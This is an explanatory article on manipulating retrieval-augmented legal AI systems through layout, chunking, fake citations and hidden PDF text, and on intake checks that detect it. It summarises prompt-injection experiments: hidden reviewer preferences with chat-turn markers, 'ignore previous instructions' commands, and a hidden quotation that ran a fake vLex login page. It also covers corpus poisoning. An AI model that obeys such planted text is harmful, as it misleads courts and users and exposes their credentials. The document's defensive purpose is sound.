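# Layout and citation manipulation in retrieval-augmented legal systems

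## How a legal retrieval system reads a document

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches passages and places them in a language model's input, and the model answers from them. Vendors of legal research tools adopted RAG largely because models working from memory tend to invent cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford-led evaluation of commercial products, describes the change as a move from a "closed-book" to an "open-book" setting.

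The documents a legal retrieval system reads may include pleadings, draft contracts and letters as well as statutes and judgments, and they often come from someone who wants a particular answer. Layout manipulation means arranging a document so that software separates a rule from its exception. Citation manipulation means adding references to a weak claim so that it looks like settled law. Neither requires writing instructions to the model into the document, as prompt injection does. Researchers have run few experiments on deliberate manipulation of legal systems, so much of what follows about it is inference from the ordinary errors of legal tools.

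In an invented example, clause 14.1 of a shop lease lets the tenant renew by written notice. Clause 14.4, which appears some distance later, reads, "Clause 14.1 does not apply to a tenant in arrears." The tenant owes two months' rent and has given written notice to renew. A law clerk asks a RAG system whether a tenant two months in arrears may renew. Under the lease as written, the answer is no. The system holds a filing from each side, both with the lease attached. The tenant's lawyer opens with clause 14.1, deals with clause 14.4 in a late footnote, and argues that the landlord waived clause 14.4 by accepting late rent for years. The landlord's lawyer prints clause 14.4 in bold on the first page and calls its strict enforcement settled law.

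### From file to answer

The system first extracts the text from each PDF, using optical character recognition for scanned pages. The extracted text can differ from what a person sees on the page, for example because the PDF contains hidden text. A plain extractor drops bold type and indentation, and it may put a footnote in the middle of an unrelated paragraph. To index statutes, *StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) added its own detection of chapters, sections and cross-references to a standard PDF library.

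The text is then cut into chunks, the passages that the system indexes and retrieves. The crude method is to cut after a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), regardless of clause numbers, often with some overlap between successive chunks. As Singh and colleagues point out, a subsection stating an exception makes no sense without the provision above it; Clause 14.4, for example, never mentions renewal.

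Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system embeds the clerk's question in the same way and compares it with the chunks, typically by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector $q$ and the chunk's vector $c$:

$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

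Retrieval returns the top k chunks, where the operator sets k. Embeddings match names and section numbers imprecisely, so some legal systems also run a keyword search. Singh and colleagues merge the two rankings by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each chunk a score of 1/(60 + its rank) in each list and adds the two scores. A chunk that ranks second in both lists (2/62, or 0.0323) scores slightly higher than one that ranks first in the keyword search and fourth in the embedding search (1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320).

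These methods all measure similarity. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a LexisNexis product, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a case called *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the names were similar. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, a theoretical paper by de Martim (2026), makes the broader argument that better embeddings will not establish whether a rule was in force on a given date, or which official act made it so, because these are not questions of similarity.

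A second model, called a reranker, may then rescore the retrieved chunks against the question to select which ones the answering model receives. Reranking does not always help. In an earlier contract benchmark cited by Singh and colleagues, a general-purpose reranker lowered recall (the share of the relevant text that the search finds) in the top 64 results from 61% to 48%.

The system now assembles the model's input by joining the operator's instructions, the question and the surviving chunks. A clause from the lease and a sentence of the tenant's argument about it are then the same kind of text, unless the system attaches a provenance label, its own record of where a passage came from and its legal status.

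Finally, the model writes an answer that cites the passages, but these citations guarantee less than they seem to. In Westlaw's research tool, some claims that rested on overruled decisions appeared with no citation. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the tool added citations after composing the statement and suppressed those to cases that Westlaw flags as no longer good law.

### How a citation works and where its weight comes from

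"Citation" has two easily confused meanings here. The system's answer cites passages, and passages written by lawyers cite law. A link from the answer to the tenant's brief proves only that the tenant's lawyer wrote the sentence.

An American case citation shows where to find a case. *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 104 (1976), lists in order the parties' names, the volume of the United States Reports (429), the page on which the case begins (97), the page that supports the point (104, the pinpoint) and the year. It omits the court's name because that series covers only the Supreme Court. A citation to *Mahan v. Plymouth County House of Corrections*, 64 F.3d 14, 18 (1st Cir. 1995), has to name the court, here the federal appeals court for the First Circuit.

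A signal word in front tells the reader how the source relates to the sentence before it. Miller, Bernache and Edwards (2021), in *Bluebook Signals Explained*, a Georgetown guide to the standard American citation manual, set out the scale. No signal at all means direct support. "See" means clear support that takes a small inference, and "cf." means support by analogy. "Contra" introduces a source that directly contradicts the proposition, and "but see" one that contradicts it by a small inference. Lawyers can also line up several sources behind one statement, which makes a string citation. In a citation sentence a full stop separates the supporting sources from the contradicting ones. A splitter that cuts at sentence ends could therefore leave the support in one chunk and the "but see" in the next, cut off from the claim it disputes. (That is an inference; Miller and colleagues were writing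 for law students.)

A decision's weight depends on the court's place in the hierarchy, whether that court binds the one now hearing the case, the date, and what later courts and legislatures did. The citation contains some of these facts, but the reader has to know from elsewhere that a First Circuit ruling can bind a federal trial court in Massachusetts but only persuade one in Texas. *The Indigo Book*, edited by Sprigman, Romig and colleagues (2023), a free guide compatible with the same manual, has separate rules for noting a decision's weight and its later history. The person writing the citation has to supply both, and a citation that omits them still looks complete.

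Commercial tools have made mistakes here even without deliberate manipulation. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on vehicle searches, as good law and cited the case that had overruled it as support. Decisions by a Ninth Circuit panel and by the en banc court, the larger bench that rehears important cases, are both labeled "9th Cir." Westlaw's tool attributed a panel's ruling to the en banc court, which had in fact overruled the panel.

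In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) set five conditions for a cited source. It must exist, support the proposition, apply in the legal context at hand, be current on the date of the analysis, and have the status that the system gives it. A well-formed citation does not establish any of these, including the source's existence.

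### The two manipulations

Context fragmentation is the separation of a statement from text needed to understand it, such as an exception, a definition or a date. It often happens unintentionally. It becomes manipulation when an author arranges a document so that software will separate them, for instance by stating a rule near the top and putting its exception in a schedule thirty pages later.

Some fragments are obviously incomplete. De Martim gives the example of an item in Article 150 of Brazil's constitution that, read alone, only names religious bodies and their charities; the prohibition that protects them is in the text that governs the item. A rule without its exception is more dangerous because it seems complete. Taranukhin and Shwartz imagine someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. Federal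 Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) gives 30 days, but the next subparagraph gives 60 when a federal agency is a party. A system that retrieved only the general rule could quote it accurately and still get the deadline wrong, just as clause 14.1 alone would suggest that the tenant can renew.

Fake authority signals affect how much a passage influences the model once the model has received it. An authority signal is any feature that suggests legal weight, such as a citation, a court's name or the phrase "settled law", whether or not the weight is real. A fake signal may be a fabricated citation, which refers to a source that does not exist, or an unsupported citation, which refers to a real source that does not back the claim. It may also be a string citation that persuades mainly through its length.

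The legal evidence on this is indirect. In *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over virtual property, the court described what the defendant company had announced about its users' rights, and Westlaw's tool reported the announcement as the court's own position. Magesh and colleagues found this error in ordinary use. A tool could probably make the same error with a brief that imitates a judgment, but their study did not test that.

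Someone inspecting the tenant's filing could not tell from the file alone whether it resulted from carelessness, ordinary advocacy or deceit. A template may have put the exception in a late footnote. The lawyer may have led with the stronger point, as lawyers are entitled to do. Or the lawyer may have tested a few popular products, seen where they split documents, and placed the exception accordingly.

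Fabricated citations are usually not good evidence of bad faith. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified over 1,000 court filings that contained them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Many of these presumably began with someone trusting a chatbot. When Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT models draft legal documents without retrieval, GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its case citations wrong by a lenient test (the case had to exist and match its name), compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Legal products also contribute to the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions filings that came before a federal court in October 2026, whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Once another firm loads such a filing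 into its own system, any mistake the first tool made becomes source material for that system.

Taranukhin and Shwartz offer a usable limit on advocacy. They say a good-faith argument can be warranted even if it loses, provided that it states current law accurately, marks any proposed extension as an argument and discloses contrary authority. They wrote this about the output of AI systems, but it also applies to briefs. The tenant's waiver argument could meet this standard. Calling waiver "settled law" based on a dissent would violate it, though the file would still show only the misstatement and not why the lawyer made it.

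### Who can put text in front of the system

None of the people listed below has to break into anything. The list is inferred from how legal work is done, because the studies discussed here did not examine attackers or their access.

| Who | Access needed | Where the text can end up |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing party | The right to file or serve documents in the case | Any system that loads the case file or the documents disclosed in it |
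| Contract counterparty | A seat in the negotiation, with drafts and schedules to send | The review tool that the other side uses for the deal |
| Client | An upload link or the lawyer's email address | The client's own matter folder, where staff may check less |
| Web publisher | A public page that a search engine indexes | Any system that searches the web, in any matter |
| Contributor to a shared database | An account with permission to add documents, or a colleague who has one | Every matter that draws on the database, until someone removes the document |

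In the lease dispute, both sides can get documents into the system by filing them. Whether a web publisher can get a page in depends on the product. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a comparison of legal research tools, ChatGPT searches the web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. That restriction keeps out a stranger's web page, but not documents that users upload.

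### Errors without any manipulation

If the clerk's system answers that the tenant may renew, that alone is poor evidence of tampering, because these systems also get ordinary questions wrong. In the study usually cited on this, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was lower partly because it gave incomplete answers more than 60% of the time. These results are now dated, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon after the test. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) also fairly criticizes the study as a snapshot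 of a few products on one set of questions.

Later tests have not repeated that measurement. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two vendors' tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Westlaw AI was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI 64%, which is poor for questions with two possible answers. However, the official answer key had gaps, and the researchers concentrated their corrections on a tool that some of them had helped to build, so the commercial scores may be somewhat too low. Persistent errors across all the systems included misread statutory exceptions, the same problem as in the lease example but without deliberate manipulation.

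Vals AI got much better results from answers collected in July 2025. On 200 US research questions, three legal products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The test did not include Westlaw or Lexis, and at least one participant is a customer of Vals AI.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) presents the newest figures, from eight systems that researchers built themselves. The systems were tested on the EU's data protection regulation and on a national civil code in French. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The rate varied considerably with the corpus. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate, 8.3%, on the civil code, but 20.1% on the regulation. All the language models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

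None of these studies planted a misleading document, and their figures measure different things. To judge whether a wrong answer suggests tampering, an operator first has to measure how often that particular system fails on untampered documents.

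## Checking what the file contains before indexing it

A PDF can show one text to a person and give another to software. The file stores instructions for drawing characters at particular points on a page, and an extractor collects those characters into a text layer, often without checking whether they are visible. In November 2025, Louisiana appeals court judge Scott Schlegel asked in *Are We Reading the Same Brief?* whether litigants might hide instructions in their filings for the AI tools that judges and clerks were starting to use. He called it a thought exercise, said he was no expert in AI security, and acknowledged that vendors might already strip hidden text. Nine months later, a Connecticut court sanctioned a litigant for hiding such instructions in his filings.

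### How the page and the text layer come apart

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025), a study of hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages, lists several ways to hide text: white type on a white page, type too small to notice, text behind an image, text beyond the edge of the page, and text in a layer that is switched off. A PDF can also hide text by drawing characters with neither outline nor fill, or by using a doctored font in which the shapes on the page do not match the underlying characters.

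Extractors differ in what text they pick up. When Murray placed text outside a page's outermost boundary or in a switched-off layer, the common tool pdftotext ignored it but ChatGPT could read it. A file that looks clean in one extractor may therefore still pass hidden text to a system that uses another.

A sender can also put text in comments, attachments, and metadata such as the title and keywords, where few people look. Whether any of it reaches the model depends on the software that loads the file. A provenance label should not copy the sender's metadata.

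Hidden text can make a factual claim instead of giving an instruction. In the lease dispute, the tenant's brief could include a sentence in white text stating that the parties had deleted clause 14.4. The brief would look ordinary to the clerk, but the model might receive the hidden sentence as an apparent fact about the lease.

Accidental extraction errors can do similar damage. PDFs often don't reliably record reading order, so the extractor has to infer it from the positions of the words. Suppose a schedule lists the tenant's rights in the left column and the conditions on them in the right. An extractor that reads across the page will mix the two columns line by line, and one that reads down each column may put a condition half a page away from the right it applies to. In a table of rents and dates, the figures may end up next to the wrong labels.

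Footnotes cause trouble too. Some tools move them all to the end of the document, which would take the tenant's footnote on clause 14.4 even further from the argument it qualifies. The small raised number can also merge with the text, so that "30 days" with footnote 4 after the number becomes "304 days". A running header can land inside a sentence that continues on the next page, leaving "Clause 14.1 does not apply to a" on one side and "tenant in arrears" on the other. (These examples are invented, but the errors follow from the way PDFs store text.)

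Concealment usually leaves invisible words in the text layer, whereas ordinary extraction errors mostly scramble visible words. This difference is a useful clue, but it is not proof of intent, because invisible text can be innocent. Schlegel mentions two such cases: the searchable layer that OCR software places behind a scanned page, and failed redactions, where someone has drawn a black bar over words without deleting them from the file.

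### The intake procedure

The steps below extend Murray's method with precautions inferred from legal practice. No published test appears to cover the whole sequence on legal files.

1. Keep the original. Store the file exactly as it arrived and record its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Do everything else on a copy. The original may become evidence, and a better tool may need to read it again later.
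2. Render every page as an image, the way an ordinary viewer would display it.
3. Read the images with optical character recognition (OCR). The result approximates what a person would see.
4. Extract the text layer and compare it with the OCR text. The extraction should cast a wide net: Murray's tool first enlarges the page boundaries and switches on hidden layers, so that its extractor does not skip anything. Include the extractor that feeds the index, since its output is what the model will receive.
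5. Flag the differences. Record the page and position of each one, and how the file draws the words (their color, size and visibility).
6. Quarantine the file, so that no part of it enters the index. Deleting a suspicious sentence and indexing the rest would leave nobody aware that the sentence had been there.
7. Have a person decide. The reviewer may release the file, replace its text layer with the OCR text, ask the sender for a clean copy or treat the matter as suspected manipulation.

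The comparison in step 4 needs some care. Take one small region of a page, and let $T$ be the set of words in its text layer and $O$ the set of words that OCR reads there. Then

$$H = T \setminus O, \qquad M = O \setminus T$$

$H$ contains words that the software can read but the reader cannot see, so they may be hidden text. $M$ contains words that the reader can see but the index would lack, such as a court stamp or a clause pasted in as a picture. Murray's tool looks only for $H$. A law firm needs to check for both, because a party could paste clause 14.4 into a copy of the lease as an image, and a search of the text layer would then miss an exception that anyone opening the file could see.

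The regions have to be small, because on a full page a hidden "not" would go unnoticed if a visible "not" appeared anywhere else. A set of words also doesn't record their order, so comparing sets can't reveal scrambled columns. Catching those requires comparing the sequence of words, and even then the OCR software may have misjudged the columns.

### How well the checks work

Murray's tool found the hidden prompt in all 26 synthetic documents made for the test and in all 113 real documents that contained one. Most of the real documents were résumés and academic preprints. The second result somewhat overstates how well the tool works, because Murray found many of the real documents by searching the web for stock phrases similar to those the tool looks for.

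The tool raised three alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, all of them false, for a false alarm rate of about 0.092%. Two came from letters outside the English alphabet that the OCR misread, and the third from a long passage in deliberately small type. The conference had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but the tool found none in the published versions. The writers may have removed them by then, or the tool may have missed them.

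A law firm should expect more false alarms than this. The tool compares a passage with its image only if the passage resembles a known prompt, such as a demand for a positive review. It would probably never examine a sentence in white text saying that the parties had deleted clause 14.4. A legal intake check has to compare everything, so any misread name or smudged page could set off a false alarm.

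Checking files also takes time. Murray's tool took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, one such laptop would need almost eight days to check 10,000 filings of similar length, and comparing every passage could take longer.

There seem to be no independent tests of extraction tools on legal filings. The closest substitute is the benchmark in *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), which has 29,322 generated PDFs, about a third of them with hidden instructions. The rest are clean files or harmless counterparts built from the same base documents, so that a detector cannot score well just by recognizing a template.

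Thienpreecha and Subramanian found that PromptGuard, a classifier for prompt injection, had low recall when given only the extracted text. Models that used only the PDF's structure, such as positions and rendering modes, were weak at distinguishing injected files from their harmless counterparts. A detector that combined structure and text correctly classified 95.9% of a balanced set of 1,946 files. This supports checking the file before text extraction discards colors and positions. However, the files were synthetic single pages, and the researchers do not claim the detector would perform as well on real documents.

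Each check has its own blind spots. The table combines findings from these two studies with inferences about legal files.

| Check | What it misses | What raises false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search for white, tiny or off-page text | Very pale text, text behind an image, doctored fonts | White headings on a dark background, small print |
| Search for invisible drawing modes | Text hidden by color, size or position | Almost any searchable scan |
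| Compare the text layer with OCR | Hidden words that repeat visible ones nearby, scrambled order | Poor scans, foreign alphabets, accessibility text, redactions |
| Search for suspicious phrases | False statements of fact, altered spellings | Judgments and articles that quote such phrases openly |
| List metadata, comments and attachments | Anything hidden on the page itself | Template fields, ordinary review comments |

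Scans will probably account for most of the review work. The text layer behind a scanned page is invisible by design and full of old recognition errors, so comparing it with fresh OCR text will turn up differences even if nobody has tampered with it. A reviewer who gets used to dismissing these false alarms would also dismiss a sentence that someone had typed into the layer on purpose. The simplest remedy is to discard the old layer and index the fresh OCR text.

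Accessibility text describes images for people who use screen readers. It is a legitimate part of the file, even though it does not appear on the page. The firm can keep it in the stored original but leave it out of the index, or index it and label it as accessibility text.

A failed redaction needs more caution. The alarm correctly detects hidden text, but the sender was trying to hide that text from everyone, and it may be privileged or confidential. The review screen should show the text's location before its contents, and the index should exclude it in any case.

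### Removing hidden text or telling the model to ignore it

All this checking is expensive, and an operator may prefer to tell the model to ignore any instructions in a document. The most detailed experiments on hidden text in PDFs come from academic peer review. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an author can sway a reviewer who uploads a paper to a chatbot and asks for a review.

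They took 26 papers that the machine-learning conference ICLR had rejected and added tiny white text to the PDFs. To get realistic review prompts, they asked four researchers to write the prompt each would use. They submitted each version of each paper to GPT-4o by hand, ten times with each of the four prompts, and repeated part of the experiment on other models with two of the papers.

One hidden text imitated a preference of the reviewer's, a wish to see the paper accepted with high scores. Another gave the model the role of a reviewer who wanted to accept it. Both began with a marker of the kind that chat systems use to open the user's turn, so that the model might take the text for part of the user's request. The average ratings, out of 10, were:

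| Model | Papers | No hidden text | Hidden preference | Hidden role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

Usage limits allowed only one attack to be tested on Claude Sonnet 4, a message meant to derail the review altogether. After much trial and error with the format, it worked in all 40 attempts.

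Hidden commands were much less effective. Collu and colleagues also tested five texts that real authors had hidden in preprints, most of them commands to ignore previous instructions and praise the paper. These had no measurable effect on GPT-4o. In an earlier trial, the model's reply to a question confirmed that its input included a hidden instruction of this kind, so the text had been extracted but the model had not followed it.

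The preferences came with the chat marker and the commands from preprints did not, so comparing them doesn't establish that models follow preferences more readily than orders. When the researchers removed the marker from a different hidden request, which asked the model to swap certain letters in its reply, the success rate on two papers fell from 90% and 95% to 0% and 5%. They did not test the preference without its marker, so the marker may explain some of the difference that seems to come from the wording.

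Crude commands can also succeed. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested simple ones on a wider range of models and found them highly effective, with acceptance rates of up to 100%. However, many of those models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without hidden text, which left little room for an increase.

Collu and colleagues did not test a general warning to ignore instructions in the PDF. In their closest test, a reviewer told GPT-4o to reject the paper. The average rating was 3.23 without hidden text, 3.58 with the hidden preference and 3.40 with the hidden role, and only three of the 80 manipulated reviews gave a very high score. GPT-4o mostly followed the reviewer's clear instruction over the hidden text. But the clerk in the lease dispute cannot tell the model which conclusion to reach, because she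 does not know whether the tenant may renew.

The case for removing hidden text therefore rests more on inference than on a direct comparison. A warning works only if the model always follows it and can tell the document's words from the user's, a distinction the chat marker appears to undermine. Text that never enters the index cannot influence the model. A warning about instructions also doesn't protect against a hidden false statement. An operator can reasonably use both methods, but the warning should be the backup.

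A filter that searches for phrases would have missed many versions of the hidden text that Collu and colleagues tested. They split keywords with hyphens or replaced letters with Cyrillic look-alikes, and the letter-swapping attack still succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 93% before the change. Switching to another PDF reader did not help either, since ChatPDF, a service with its own parser, passed the hidden text to the model in their tests. They expected OCR to stop such text but to introduce recognition errors and lose figures, and they did not test it.

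These tests involved neither legal tasks nor retrieval. The chatbots received whole papers, whereas in a RAG system one hidden sentence might never reach the model. Repeating the sentence would improve the attack's chances. When the researchers put one weak attack on every page instead of only the first, its success rate on one paper rose from 5% to 80%. In a RAG system, repetition would also put the text in many more chunks. Collu and colleagues took their text-hiding tool from a 2025 paper by Castagnaro, Salviati and others on attacks against RAG document loaders. They cite that paper for the finding that how text is hidden seems to make little difference to the model.

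The researchers ran these experiments between March and August 2025, and newer models may behave differently. They report that the derailing message still worked on GPT-5.

### A legal product that read hidden text

A legal assistant has failed in the way these experiments suggest. PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)* describes the security company's December 2025 tests of Vincent, the AI assistant of the legal research platform vLex. The researchers hid a made-up witness quotation, which contained web page code, in white text at the end of a document. When a user asked Vincent to list the document's direct quotes, it included the hidden one, and the user's browser ran the code. A fake vLex login page then covered the screen and sent whatever the user typed to the attacker.

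Warning Vincent to ignore instructions in the file would probably not have helped, because the hidden text contained none and Vincent did what the user had asked. Comparing the page with the text layer would have exposed the extra quotation. A separate safeguard, refusing to run code from the model's answers, would have stopped the login page.

PromptArmor says that its findings did not include code running on vLex's servers or the theft of other customers' data. It reported the problem privately, and vLex made changes in line with its recommendations before publication. PromptArmor also advises vLex users to keep untrusted documents in separate collections, restrict who can see those collections, and ban uploads from unverified internet sources. Separating and restricting collections suits litigation better than banning uploads, since a law firm cannot refuse to read what the other side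 serves.

### What vendors say about visible text

After the Connecticut case, Thomson Reuters claimed in *When a filing says one thing to the judge* that its assistant CoCounsel was already protected. The company says CoCounsel runs imported Word and PDF files through OCR, which captures only text that a person can see. The design makes sense, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, published without test results.

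The claim is also slightly oversimplified. Murray found that Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, could read almost-white text on a white background that people could not see, and had to blur faint areas of the page to prevent this. CoCounsel may use different software or a similar correction. A buyer can check by uploading a harmless document with one invented file number in white, another in very pale gray and a third in tiny type, and asking CoCounsel for all the file numbers. The test is worth repeating with emails, spreadsheets and web pages, which are not mentioned in the claim.

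Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, suggest asking every vendor what it strips from an uploaded file, what it flags and whether it keeps a findable record of the flag. The two lawyers want the check done when a document enters the system, because a reader cannot tell from the answer whose instructions the model followed. Such a check worked in a real court in May 2026, when Galileu, the AI system of Brazil's labor courts, flagged a hidden instruction before the model processed it.

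### Manipulation in plain sight

Intake checks look for differences between what a person sees and what software reads, so they cannot catch manipulation in text visible to both. Kancelaria Skarbiec's *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), a commentary by a Polish law firm, argues that visible text is the greater danger in contracts, citing phrases such as "generally accepted practice" that an experienced lawyer skims over but a model may give weight to. The firm acknowledges that no controlled experiment has shown whether openly stated preferences of this kind work in contracts.

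Both filings in the lease dispute would pass every check described here. The tenant's footnote on clause 14.4 comes late but is legible, and the landlord's claim that the law is settled is the same in the text layer as on the page. Even when every word in a file is correct and in order, the software can separate clause 14.1 from its exception when it cuts the file into chunks.

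## Splitting documents without separating rules from exceptions

Under the first sentence of Section 112 of the German Civil Code, a minor who runs a business with the approval of their legal representative and the family court has full capacity to make the contracts that the business entails. The second sentence excludes any transaction for which the representative would need the court's approval. *Chunking German Legal Code* (Prior, Milanova and Schultz, 2026) gives an example in which a splitter put the rule at the end of one chunk and the exception at the start of the next, even though it used a language model to choose where each chunk should begin. A system that retrieved only the first chunk could wrongly answer that no limits apply to the minor.

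The German legislature was not trying to mislead anyone. A party who is can probably get the same result with ordinary drafting habits.

### Layouts that pull related text apart

The simplest way to separate a rule from its exception is to put a lot of text between them. A brief can state a rule, cite ten cases for it and only then mention the exception. Lawyers skip over string citations, but a token-based splitter counts every case name, volume number and pinpoint. A citation as short as the one to *Estelle v. Gamble* takes roughly 20 tokens, so ten of that length add about 200.

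Footnotes in legal documents contain definitions and exceptions, as *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* points out (Kulkarni, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026). Splitting the document by token count or at sentence ends loses the link between a footnote and the main text it qualifies, even when the extractor has kept every footnote.

A definition much further away in the document can also change the answer. If page 2 of the lease defined "arrears" as more than three months' unpaid rent, a tenant who owed two months' rent could renew after all, but neither clause 14.1 nor clause 14.4 would mention the definition. Prior and colleagues note that provisions in the German code that use the word "consumer" rely on the definition in section 13 without citing it.

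Software can detect explicit cross-references more easily, but statutes contain many of them. Section 437 of the German code sets out a buyer's remedies for defective goods by referring to at least five other sections. Singh and colleagues counted 1,131 cross-references in the 517 sections of India's Code of Criminal Procedure.

A fragment of a table or of a section with a heading may look complete. Suppose a schedule to the lease has a column headed "Renewal allowed if rent is up to date". A splitter that cuts the table by row may produce the chunk "Unit 6, five years, yes", without the heading that contains the condition. A heading can also be broader than the paragraph below it supports. The landlord's brief might put "Courts always enforce arrears clauses" above a paragraph that describes one court's decision and mentions only in its last sentence that another court disagreed. A chunk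 that stops before that sentence includes the claim but omits the disagreement.

The legal studies discussed below used ordinary texts, so it is an inference that someone could exploit these layouts on purpose.

### The arithmetic of fixed-length chunks

Suppose a splitter cuts a document into chunks of $L$ tokens, and successive chunks overlap by $o$ tokens. A new chunk then starts every $S = L - o$ tokens. Let $m$ be the number of tokens from the start of the rule to the end of the exception, with $m \le L$. The rule and exception stay together only if some chunk contains the whole span.

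Take the last chunk that starts at or before the beginning of the span. It extends further than any earlier chunk, so if the span does not fit there, it does not fit anywhere. Let $r$ be the number of tokens between the start of that chunk and the start of the span. It can be anything from 0 to $S - 1$, and the span fits when $r + m \le L$. If the span is equally likely to start at any position, the probability that it stays whole is

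$$P = \min\left(1,\ \frac{L-m+1}{S}\right)$$

This probability is 1 when $m \le o + 1$. An overlap of 50 tokens therefore guarantees that a span will appear whole in at least one chunk only if the span is no longer than 51 tokens, although it improves the odds for longer ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the tenant's lawyer had stated the right to renew and its exception together in 120 tokens, instead of using a late footnote. If the system splits the document into 500-token chunks that overlap by 50 tokens, the passage has a 381/450, or 84.7%, chance of fitting entirely within one chunk. If the lawyer puts 200 tokens of citations between the rule and the exception, the passage grows to 320 tokens and the chance falls to 181/450, or 40.2%.

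A separated exception may still reach the model, because the search can retrieve its chunk as well. Suppose the search has found the rule and has a 50% chance of also finding a separated exception. The exception is then missing from the model's input in 7.7% of cases without the citations and 29.9% with them. If the chance were 90%, the figures would be 1.5% and 6.0%. For an exception like clause 14.4, which never mentions renewal, the chance could easily be below 50%.

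The table applies the same formula to other settings. The last column compares the number of chunks with the setting in the example.

| Chunk length | Overlap | 120-token span stays whole | 320-token span stays whole | Number of chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 76.2% | 36.2% | 0.9 times |
| 500 | 50 | 84.7% | 40.2% | 1 |
| 500 | 150 | 100% | 51.7% | 1.3 times |
| 500 | 319 | 100% | 100% | 2.5 times |
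| 1,000 | 50 | 92.7% | 71.7% | 0.5 times |

An overlap of 319 tokens guarantees that at least one chunk will contain the whole of the longer span, but the operator has to embed and store about 2.5 times as many chunks, and the near-duplicates take up places in the search results. Another 200 tokens of citations would be enough to defeat the guarantee, because the span would grow to 520 tokens and could not fit in a 500-token chunk, whatever the overlap.

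The formula assumes that cuts fall at random, which is reasonable unless the document's author has tested the product to see where it cuts. Many splitters also cut at the end of a paragraph when possible, so an operator who wants real figures has to run the same document through the system in different layouts.

The limited evidence on overlap is discouraging. Prior and colleagues tested 21 ways of splitting the German code on 525 questions from laypeople. Fixed-length windows did badly, and the largest windows, which overlapped by a quarter of their length, had the lowest recall of all. The researchers conclude that overlap makes conditions less likely to be separated from their consequences but doesn't eliminate the problem. They detail only two fixed-length settings, both with a one-quarter overlap, so the results don't show how a larger overlap would perform.

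Longer chunks look attractive in the table, but they are harder to find. *Smart Content Ingestion* explains this with an approximation in which a chunk's vector is the average of the vectors of its $n$ sentences:

$$e(c) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(s_i)$$

In a chunk of 20 sentences, the one sentence that answers the question contributes only a twentieth of the chunk's vector, so the chunk may not reach the top results.

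*Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) avoids the dilemma by searching short chunks and returning the longer passages that contain them.

### Chunking also breaks up hostile text

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a collection so that a system will retrieve them and give the attacker's answer. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured what chunking does to such documents. Their signal retention rate compares the best chunk of a hostile document $D$ with the whole document:

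$$\text{SRR} = \frac{\max_{c}\ \text{sim}(q,c)}{\text{sim}(q,D)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $c$ ranges over the document's chunks, and sim is the retriever's similarity score. A rate of 1 means one chunk matches the question as well as the whole document does. A low rate means splitting has scattered the content that made the document match across different chunks.

The researchers used 100 documents and a general-knowledge question set. With 128-character chunks, three older attacks had median rates of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34. Every document from these attacks fell below 0.70, which Nie and colleagues set as the threshold for reliably surviving a reranker. Attacks designed with chunking in mind kept most of their signal, with a median rate of 0.81 at the same chunk size. In a related test, one of the older attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 88.2% of the time in a system without chunking or reranking,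 but only 13.3% of the time with both.

A legal system probably gets less protection than these figures suggest. A chunk of 128 characters is only about a line and a half of a brief. With 512-character chunks, the older attacks' median rates were about 0.39 higher, close to the threshold. A 500-token chunk is several times longer than that. The tests also included no legal documents.

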